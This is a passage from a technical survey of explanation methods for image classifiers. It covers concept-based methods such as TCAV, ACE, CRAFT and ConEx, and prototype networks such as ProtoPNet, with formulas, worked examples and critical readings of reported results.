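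Saliency maps can sometimes reveal an unsuspected fault, such as the aeroplane padding that SpRAy uncovered. That padding was always at the border of the picture, so it showed up clearly on the maps. A background blur, however, covers a large and varying area, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the classifier relied on the blur.

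## Adding concepts without changing the network

Post-hoc concept methods try to show what the network responded to as well as where. Most represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces for a picture. Moving in the "stripes" direction might increase the activation of channel 12 and slightly decrease that of channel 300.

### Testing a concept that the user supplies

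*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user choose the concept. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The software runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

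The software then asks how the logit of class $k$ changes when the activations move a little in that direction. Write $f(x)$ for the activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit:

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:\,S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$. If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a concept that barely raises the logit in every picture scores higher than one that raises it strongly in most but not all. On the feature map just before ResNet-50's linear head, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

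The result also depends on the pictures used as examples of the concept. Suppose a layer has only the stripes and yellow channels from the earlier example, and a class depends on yellow alone, with a gradient of (0, 2). If most of the striped examples are wasps, which are also yellow, they differ from random pictures in both channels, and the concept vector may be (0.8, 0.6). The derivative is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the class seems to depend on stripes.

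Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for dots in zebras. It wouldn't remove the error with the wasps, because that error would recur in every run.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the caption or the object, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps correctly judged whether the caption or the object mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about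 as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV had an advantage because the experimenters already knew which two concepts to test.

### Finding concepts by clustering

A user who doesn't suspect a fault won't collect examples of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) therefore automates the search for concepts with a method called ACE. It takes 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the rest with grey and records the network's activations. K-means clustering then sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group, drops groups that are small or come from too few pictures, and computes a TCAV score for each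 remaining group.

For basketball pictures, the most important concept in an Inception-v3 network was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. A user who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" would have missed this.

They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they tried, the network still predicted the right class more than 80% of the time. The arrangement of the parts seems to matter little for those classes, which neither a heatmap nor a list of concepts would show.

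ACE's groups depend on how it segments the images. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, object that the segmentation ignores what the network has learned, so ACE explains regions of the image rather than the network's internal concepts. They add that a network trained on whole scenes is likely to respond unusually to isolated crops.

### Factorising the activations

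CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoids the grey filling by using rectangular crops. It takes them from all the pictures that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, since the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. The activations of $n$ crops in $p$ channels form a table $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

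$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, a mix of channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. A crop can contain several concepts, whereas in ACE each segment belongs to just one group.

For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and calculates the amount of each concept. A saliency method can then explain one of these amounts instead of the class score, which gives a separate map for each concept. If a concept seems to mix several patterns, the user can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged those patterns.

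Fel and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and what they call "ski pants", which people often wear in pictures of snow shovelling. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the astronaut's legs without suggesting why they counted towards that label.

### Following single channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) uses the network's own channels as concepts. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) run LRP back to a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and then continue back to the pixels. This gives a map for that channel, and the map's values sum to the channel's contribution to the score.

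In the 2 by 2 example, the CAM was 4, 3, 0 and 2. Splitting it by channel gives 4, 1, 0 and 0 for stripes and 0, 2, 0 and 2 for yellow. The two maps add up to the original and show which cells would lose evidence in a black-and-white copy of the picture.

A channel has no name, so the user also needs example patches. Achtibat and colleagues choose the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to a class, rather than the usual choice of those that activate it most strongly, because a channel can respond strongly to something that does not affect the class score. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. Using CRP, they found that a dotted texture, mostly on the body, contributed more than the red spot or the black eye.

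The same procedure can trace a channel back to earlier ones. Achtibat and colleagues labelled one channel in a VGG-16 network "animal on branch". For one picture of a bee-eater, its relevance came partly from channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Networks often spread one pattern over several channels, and one channel may respond to several unrelated patterns. Two of the leading channels for the flicker both responded to dots. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small second network, trained on the activations $a$ of the frozen classifier, that rewrites them as a longer list of features $z$ and then reconstructs them:

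$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \min\ \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The last term penalises active features, so only a few are nonzero for any one input, though there may be thousands in total. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, much like a concept in CRAFT, but the features cover the whole dataset instead of one class. The reconstruction error, $a-\hat a$, still influences the classifier's output but is not assigned to any feature.

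In 2025 Mateusz Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image network. They reported that the autoencoders' features each matched a single recognisable pattern more consistently than CLIP's own neurons did. Changing a feature also changed the text a language model produced from CLIP's output, which is evidence that later processing uses these features. The result is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because the experiment steered generated text and didn't explain a label.

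### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with words instead of activations. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text describes, then searches pictures of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of those pictures and meets a 20% threshold for overlap with the object's outline. This left 348 concepts for the CUB birds, 189 for Stanford Dogs and 3,602 for ImageNet, although the appendix also gives the ImageNet number as 4,602.

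ConEx then computes the network's activations for a segment such as a beak. For a convolutional network, it passes the picture and the segment's outline through the network together and keeps, at every layer, only the activations from inside the outline. This avoids the artificial edge that placing the beak on a black or grey background would add. At the first layer, ConEx also fills the pixels just outside the outline with the average of their visible neighbours, so that the border doesn't distort the result. For a vision transformer, it takes the vectors of the patches that overlap the segment from a middle layer and averages them.

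The concept vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the concept minus the average of 100 that show other concepts. Weighting the feature map's channels by this vector gives a map $M_k$ of where concept $k$ appears. ConEx multiplies $M_k$ by LRP relevance to obtain the concept's importance map, then adds up the maps of all the class's concepts. The weight of each concept is the relative fall in the class probability when its region is blank:

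$$w_k=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

Two new metrics measure how good the vectors are. Vector-concept match (VCM) is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high VCM should mean that the vector captures the right pattern. Concept-class match (CCM) is the cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class logit. A high CCM should mean that the pattern raises the class score.

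These are the reported scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. MCD is another method that discovers concepts automatically, and IIA is Iterated Integrated Attributions.

| Test | ConEx | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 59.11 | 58.03 (IIA) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 8.49 | 9.53 (IIA) |
| Insertion by concept (higher is better) | 51.20 | 48.16 (MCD) |
| Deletion by concept (lower is better) | 8.74 | 9.56 (MCD) |
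| VCM (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 (MCD) |
| CCM (higher is better) | 28.01 | 23.04 (ACE) |

Grad-CAM scored 54.81 on Insertion and 12.74 on Deletion. ConEx beat the best saliency method by about one point on each test, and both tests have the problems with filled-in pixels described earlier. Elisha and colleagues tried several ways of filling in the pixels and found that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, whereas it changed in the much larger comparison by Picard and colleagues.

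On FunnyBirds, where removing a part leaves no hole in the image, ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness and the next-best method scored 0.61. This score is one half plus half the average rank correlation between the attributions and the drops in the logit when parts are removed, so 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. The experiment used the five known bird parts as concepts, so it didn't test how well ConEx discovers concepts.

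The concept metrics are weaker evidence. The CCM values look like cosines multiplied by 100, which would make the best one about 0.28. VCM measures how closely a vector resembles segments that show the concept, but not whether the vector distinguishes them from other segments. Suppose segments with the concept have activations of (4, 3) and all other segments have (3, 4). The difference, (1, −1), separates the two kinds perfectly but has a VCM of 0.14. The vector (4, 3) has a VCM of 1, although its cosine similarity to the other segments is 0.96.

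A more serious limitation is that the vocabulary may omit spurious cues. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations, but a faithful explanation has to show any spurious cue the network relies on. A language model asked about horses is unlikely to list the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in the corner of horse photographs, and the filter favours attributes that lie on the object. ConEx could therefore attribute a prediction to manes and hooves when the classifier actually relies on the tag.

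For vision transformers, ConEx produces only class-level results. It can rank concepts for "husky" in general but can't map them in one photograph.

### Who names the concepts

The other methods, ACE, CRAFT and CRP, produce groups of patches or pictures, and a person then decides what each group has in common and names it. Achtibat and colleagues say that their labels rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples, and Fel and colleagues warn that hard-to-define concepts may invite confirmation bias.

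Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These labels lead to different predictions about a picture of someone seen from behind, and the segments alone don't show which label is right.

Starting with words doesn't remove the problem. In a study with 58 people, participants found 70% of ConEx's concepts recognisable, compared with 62% for MCD and 50% for ACE. They matched a highlighted concept to the correct group of examples 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. The study tested whether people understand the concepts, not whether the network uses them.

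Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) move further from the network in *SketchXplain*, which draws the supposed evidence as a simple sketch using a concept bottleneck (a model that predicts named concepts first). They acknowledge that the extra steps "rationalize beyond the scope of the original prediction model".

### How stable the concepts are

A factorisation can have several equally good solutions. Suppose three crops have stripes and yellow activations of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), pure stripes and pure yellow, reproduce all three exactly. The concepts (3, 1) and (1, 3) do too, since the middle crop is the sum of half of each. A user given the first solution would report that the network combines stripes with yellow, while a user given the second would report that it recognises two kinds of patch, each a mixture of both.

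Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solution may not be unique. They found little variation between runs, which suggests the method is stable in the settings they tested but doesn't show that the solution is correct. The evidence is worse for sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Fel and another group of colleagues reported that identical autoencoders trained on similar image data can learn sharply different features. They made the features more stable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations.

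The results also depend on the user's settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, sorts segments into 10 groups by default instead of 25. ACE sometimes splits what people regard as one concept, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, and using fewer groups could merge them. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats the three differently. In ConEx, stricter filters cut the ImageNet vocabulary to 1,022 concepts and looser ones raised it to 5,835. Both changes made the maps score worse on Insertion and Deletion.

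How a vector is calculated seems to matter less than these choices. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces TCAV's linear classifier with a faster procedure and reports similar explanations, both for user-supplied concepts and for those that ACE finds. The number of examples clearly matters when it is small. ConEx's VCM was 0.55 with 10 segments on each side, 0.68 with 50 and 0.71 with 200.

A short list of concepts can lose some of the network's information. Boubekki and Clemmensen clustered the activations of a frozen ResNet-34 into ten concepts per class and predicted the bird species just by counting which class's concepts appeared most often in a picture. This was right for 75.2% of the CUB test pictures, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding activations from two earlier stages made the concept maps more detailed but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

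### Several concepts at once

Most of these methods give each concept one importance value, which can hide how the concepts combine. To rank its concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random factor $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and observes the output $Y$. The total Sobol index measures how much of the variation in $Y$ involves concept $i$, either alone or together with others:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

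$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the factors except $M_i$. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in the order ranked by this index, the class score fell faster than when they used TCAV's order, so the index identifies influential concepts.

But consider again one network that needs both a black wing and a yellow breast to recognise a goldfinch, and another that needs either. With two concepts, simple versions of their outputs are

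$$Y_{\text{both}}=M_1M_2,\qquad Y_{\text{either}}=1-(1-M_1)(1-M_2)$$

In both cases the variance of $Y$ is 7/144 and the index of each concept is (1/36) ÷ (7/144) = 4/7, so the explanations are identical. The two indices add up to 8/7, and a sum above 1 shows that the concepts interact, but not how. ConEx gives different explanations for the two networks but, like covering one part at a time, it gives a blank map when either part alone is enough.

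CRP's graphs come closest to showing combinations, because they trace a channel to the earlier channels that fed it. But they divide up the relevance for one image and don't show what would happen if a contribution were missing.

Whether the added detail helps people depends on the task. Fel and colleagues showed participants example pictures with a network's predictions and explanations, then asked them to predict its labels for new pictures. For a classifier of huskies and wolves with a known bias, participants were right 94% of the time on average with CRAFT's concepts, 82% with Grad-CAM and 62% without explanations. For fossil and modern leaves, the averages were 86% with CRAFT and 85% with SmoothGrad, an ordinary saliency method. For a network that confused red foxes with kit foxes, participants averaged 52% with CRAFT and 60% without explanations.

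## Classifiers that compare image parts with prototypes

ACE, CRAFT and ConEx report concepts that are not part of the classifier's own calculation, so a user has to check separately that the two agree. A prototype classifier compares parts of an image with example patches, and these comparisons both produce the class score and serve as the explanation. Most networks of this kind are based on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) described in the preprint *This Looks Like That*, published in final form in 2019.

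### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

ProtoPNet keeps the backbone of an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-34 and replaces its head. Two small layers added after the backbone give the feature map 128, 256 or 512 channels, so each cell in its 7 by 7 grid holds a vector $z$ of that length. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the 200 species in CUB.

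The network measures the squared distance between a prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z,p_j)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, and the similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows. For each prototype the network keeps only the highest similarity on the grid. The head then takes a weighted sum for each class:

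$$g_j=\max_z\,\mathrm{sim}(z,p_j),\qquad s_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,g_j$$

Suppose a feature map has 2 by 2 cells and two channels, stripes and yellow. Species A has the prototype (0.9, 0.2) and species B has (0.2, 0.9).

| Cell | Stripes, yellow | Squared distance to A | Similarity to A | Squared distance to B | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
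| Top right | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Bottom left | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Bottom right | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 2.49 |

The best match for A's prototype is the top-left cell, and for B's it is the bottom-right cell. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the logits are 4.61 for A and 2.49 for B, and species A gets a probability of about 89%. The explanation shows the top-left patch beside A's training patch, the bottom-right patch beside B's, and the two similarities.

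This account shows exactly how the score follows from the similarities. It doesn't show how the backbone computed (0.9, 0.1), which is as opaque as in any other network, or in what respect the two patches are alike. A reader could compare the two coordinates in this example, but a real prototype has at least 128, and none has a name. To show which properties make patches similar, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a post-hoc step that alters properties such as colour or shape and records how the similarity changes.

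### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet's training starts with the backbone and the prototypes. The head stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the loss includes a cluster cost and a separation cost:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\,\in P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\,\notin P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

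Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the class of picture $i$. The cluster cost is low if every picture has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low if all patches of every picture are far from the prototypes of other classes.

At this point the prototypes are arbitrary vectors, which nobody can look at. The next stage, projection, therefore replaces each one with the closest patch vector from the training pictures of its class:

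$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\,\in\,\text{patches of the class}}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

After projection, each prototype is the feature vector of a real training patch.

Moving the prototypes can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the top logit exceeds the runner-up by at least $2m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and δ lies between 0 and 1. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the guarantee requires a gap of more than 20 log 2, or about 13.9, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one between the two classes. The theorem does not cover less confident predictions, so the user has to measure the accuracy again after projection.

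The last stage trains only the head. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

Some prototypes show background. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this contradicts the aim of learning parts of the object. Chen and colleagues remove prototypes whose closest training patches come from a mixture of classes. This filter would miss backgrounds that occur with only one species, such as open sea behind an albatross, which are the most likely to mislead the classifier.

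### Shared prototypes and trees

Few people will inspect 2,000 prototypes, many of which are near-duplicates because related species have similar parts. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) summarises several networks that use fewer. ProtoPShare merges prototypes with similar meanings, while ProtoPool learns during training which classes should use which prototypes. A prototype shared by two classes can't explain why the network preferred one to the other, so the explanation has to come from prototypes they don't share.

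ProtoTree arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) gives the similarity between an image and a prototype as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the prototype's distance to the closest image patch, so the value lies between 0 and 1. Each node sends that fraction of the weight it receives to the "present" branch and the rest to the "absent" branch. If two successive prototypes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the leaf for "first part present, second part absent" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the weight. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities across the leaves.

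A tree shows how parts combine. A heatmap can't show this, and a plain sum of similarities shows it only in a limited way. But a tree also uses a part's absence as evidence, a kind of reasoning that ProtoPNet's last training stage suppresses.

### Prototypes that repeat one another

ProtoPNet's loss allows all ten prototypes of a species to represent the same part. The cluster cost requires only one of them to be close to a patch. The explanation may then list the wing several times and omit the legs and tail.

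Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measured this repetition by drawing a box of fixed size around the best match for each of a class's prototypes. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes, so a higher score means less repetition. They tested networks with five prototypes per class, built on DINOv2 ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. On the CUB bird dataset, ProtoPNet scored 12%, TesNet, whose training pushes its prototypes towards right angles to one another, 82%, and ProtoPool 90%.

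Their own method scored 94%. They call it non-parametric because it finds prototypes by clustering. For each class, it collects the patch vectors that a frozen transformer produces for the object and groups similar ones into clusters of equal size, which prevents any one cluster from covering the whole bird. Each prototype is the running average of its cluster. The researchers then freeze the prototypes and train an added transformer block, with a loss that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype.

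Leaving out that loss lowered the accuracy only from 91.0% to 90.8%, but it lowered the distinctiveness score from 97% to 80%. Checking only the accuracy would have missed that the explanations had become more repetitive. Unlike in ProtoPNet, each prototype is an average of many patches rather than an actual patch, so the training patch that the user sees is only the closest available illustration of it.

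Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute the repetition to ordinary training. Long training makes the feature vectors of a class converge on their average, which is called neural collapse. If every patch of a goldfinch had nearly the same vector, all the goldfinch prototypes would end up close to that vector too. But researchers originally described neural collapse for a single vector per image, and Jia and colleagues extend it to every patch without measuring whether the patches converge.

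Their network, AMP, requires the prototypes of a class to have a length of 1 and to be exactly at right angles, so they can't coincide. Its class score is

$$s_c=\sum_k\sigma_{c,k}\max_{h,w}\big(u_{c,k}^{\top}z_{h,w}\big)^2$$

Here $u_{c,k}$ is a prototype and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is its weight, which training can reduce to exactly zero. Most bird pictures have three active prototypes and most car pictures have four. *OPAL* (2026), short for Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning, is named after the same kind of constraint.

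Prototypes at right angles can still score highest at the same place in an image. A patch with the vector (3, 3), for example, has a squared projection of 9 onto both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Jia and colleagues therefore add one penalty for maps that overlap and another for maps that are too spread out. Squaring causes a separate problem, because projections of 3 and −3 get the same score even if the patches look nothing alike.

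When Jia and colleagues removed the right-angle constraint, accuracy on the birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and a score for how consistently each prototype marks the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0. The constraint helps in their network, whether or not neural collapse is the reason.

### Accuracy beside the plain backbone

The table gives accuracies in percent. All the pictures are cropped to the object, using boxes supplied with the datasets.

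| Source and pictures | Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CUB, 224 pixels | VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | – |
| | ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | – |
| | DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | – |
| Jia and colleagues, CUB, 448 pixels | ResNet-34 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 85.5 |
| | DenseNet-161 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| Jia and colleagues, Cars, 448 pixels | ResNet-34 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
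| | DenseNet-161 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 |

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the birds and 3 on the cars. Jia and colleagues report that AMP is more accurate than the plain network in every comparison, which would mean that constraining the prototypes makes the network more accurate as well as easier to explain.

Their plain networks look weak, though. Their ResNet-34 reaches 80.0% on the birds, while the one that Chen and colleagues trained reaches 82.3% with smaller pictures. On the cars, Borycki and colleagues list a plain ResNet-34 at 92.6%, above AMP's 91.3%. PMG, a network built for fine-grained classes without any built-in explanation, is also more accurate than AMP on both datasets with every backbone that Jia and colleagues tried. Good prototype networks seem to come close to ordinary ones, but a careful comparison would probably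 still show them to be slightly less accurate.

Cropping photographs to a box drawn around the bird also has a large effect on accuracy. ProtoPNet's accuracy falls from 78.0% on cropped photographs to 72.7% on whole ones with VGG-19, and from 80.1% to 75.7% with DenseNet-161. Chen and colleagues don't give whole-photograph results for the plain versions of these backbones, so their paper doesn't show how much accuracy ProtoPNet loses relative to them without cropping. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raises accuracy to 80.8% on whole photographs and 84.8% on cropped ones, but triples the number of prototypes behind each score.

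### When similar vectors don't look similar

ProtoPNet's explanation establishes only that two patches have similar feature vectors, though readers naturally take it to mean that the patches look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on CUB showing that patches can look alike without having similar feature vectors, and vice versa.

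In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified picture of a bird whose head matched a head prototype. They calculated a change of at most 8/255 per colour value, too small for a person to notice, that moved the match elsewhere. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had originally received. All the altered pictures still got the correct label, so checking the labels would not have revealed the error. Because the researchers designed the noise for this purpose, the experiment shows that such errors are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary photographs.

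The other experiment is more worrying for practical use. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 species at random, applied strong JPEG compression to the pictures of those species and trained ProtoPNets on all 200. Compressed test pictures of the chosen species matched their prototypes well. Without the compression, the same pictures look almost identical to a person, but their similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell. Something similar could happen if different hospitals supplied the pictures for different diseases.

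The networks had evidently learned to use the compression as a sign of the species. Their explanations were faithful in that the stated similarities were correct, but they only placed one bird part beside another, which was too coarse to reveal the fault. A better heatmap wouldn't have revealed it either, because compression affects the whole picture.

Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on deliberately disturbed pictures and on more varied copies, though this somewhat reduced its accuracy. PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a related idea to learn its prototypes. It trains on two altered copies of each picture and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. If the alterations change colour or contrast, the prototypes should depend less on those properties, but this protects only against the kinds of change the designers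 included. PIP-Net can also flag a picture that contains none of its prototypes as unlike the training data.

### Where the matching patch really is

The network compares vectors on a 7 by 7 grid, but the user sees a box on the photograph. To make the box, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the rectangle encloses at least about 2,500 pixels, however strong or weak the match is. CAM and Grad-CAM use the same enlargement step, so the self-explaining model also relies on a saliency map.

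Xu-Darme and colleagues checked these maps with a small Deletion test. They blacked out up to 2% of the pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded how much of the similarity remained. They compared the maps with PRP, a form of LRP with an added rule for the similarity layer, and with a random choice of pixels. They also counted how many of the displayed patches had less than 5% of their area on the bird. These results are for CUB test pictures with a ResNet-50 backbone, and only ProtoPNet used cropped pictures.

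| | Enlarged grid | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet: share of similarity left | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree: share of similarity left | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoPNet: patches off the bird | 8.8% | 8.0% | – |
| ProtoTree: patches off the bird | 51.9% | 0.5% | – |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged grid was barely better than choosing pixels at random. A user relying on it would have concluded that about half of the matches were with branches and sky, whereas PRP placed nearly all of them on the bird. PRP's patches are plausible because they fall on the bird, but the evidence that they are more faithful is the larger drop in similarity. Filling the deleted pixels with black could distort the result, although Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the problem by deleting very few pixels.

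A second problem is that the value in a cell depends on pixels outside its box, which better drawing can't fix. Sacha and colleagues measured this by changing only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to weaken the match with the best-matching prototype. If the box contained all the evidence for the match, the similarity would not change. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by an average of 23.7% for birds and 28.4% for cars. The changes also lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2% on birds and from 88.1% to 78.1% on cars.

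They then retrained the networks to discourage this dependence. During training, the software masks everything outside the box, runs the masked picture through the network and penalises the difference between the two similarity maps. It also covers random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. After this, the same attack lowered ProtoPNet's similarity by only 1.7% for birds and 1.3% for cars, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The second run makes training about 40% slower.

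The repair helps some models more than others. For ProtoPool, the drop in similarity only shrank from 11.2% to 8.4%. TesNet did best with the random rectangles alone, which cut its drop from 3.4% to 0.1%. Because the backbone can still mix in distant pixels, a small drop on this test doesn't guarantee a small drop under other kinds of change.

The problem is worse in vision transformers, because attention lets every patch draw on all the others. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran each explained region through the transformer by itself. On the CUB bird dataset, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for the clustering method of Zhu and colleagues, by 40 for ProtoPNet and by 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT close to chance. Some of this loss must come from the unfamiliar input, since the networks had never processed isolated regions. But retraining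 the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, a network that works this way from the start. It divides the object into six parts, processes each part alone and each pair of parts together, and adds up the resulting terms to get the logit. The rank correlation between the terms and the effect of removing a part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks. They also report a higher average accuracy over 11 datasets than earlier interpretable transformers, although their main version uses a much larger transformer than a ViT-B.

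They describe each term as depending only on the pixels it is credited to, but that isn't quite true of the formula. The network has to use the whole picture to decide where each part begins and ends, and it multiplies each part's term by the share of the object that the part covers. If the edge of the photograph cuts off a bird's tail, the head counts for more, even though its pixels are the same.

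## Obtaining prototypes from a network that is already trained

ProtoPNet and its successors can't explain a label that an ordinary ResNet-50 has already assigned. Several methods extract prototypes from the ordinary network instead. EPIC does this without changing any of the network's predictions.

### Channels as prototypes

The simplest approach is to treat each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels as a prototype. To illustrate channel $k$, the software adds up its values over the grid and finds the training pictures with the highest totals, usually five:

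$$\mathrm{activ}(Z;k)=\sum_{h,w}Z[h,w,k]$$

The five pictures should have something in common, but in an ordinary network they often don't. Borycki and colleagues show rows of pictures from a ResNet-18 that look randomly chosen. Training rewards correct labels regardless of which channels carry the information, so a single channel often mixes several patterns.

EPIC measures this mixing with a score called purity. It finds the cell where channel $k$ is highest and takes the vector $p$ of all the channels in that cell:

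$$\mathrm{purity}(I,k)=\frac{p_k}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

The purity for picture $I$ is 1 if every other channel is zero in that cell, and about 0.02 if all 2,048 channels have the same positive value there.

### Rewriting the last layer

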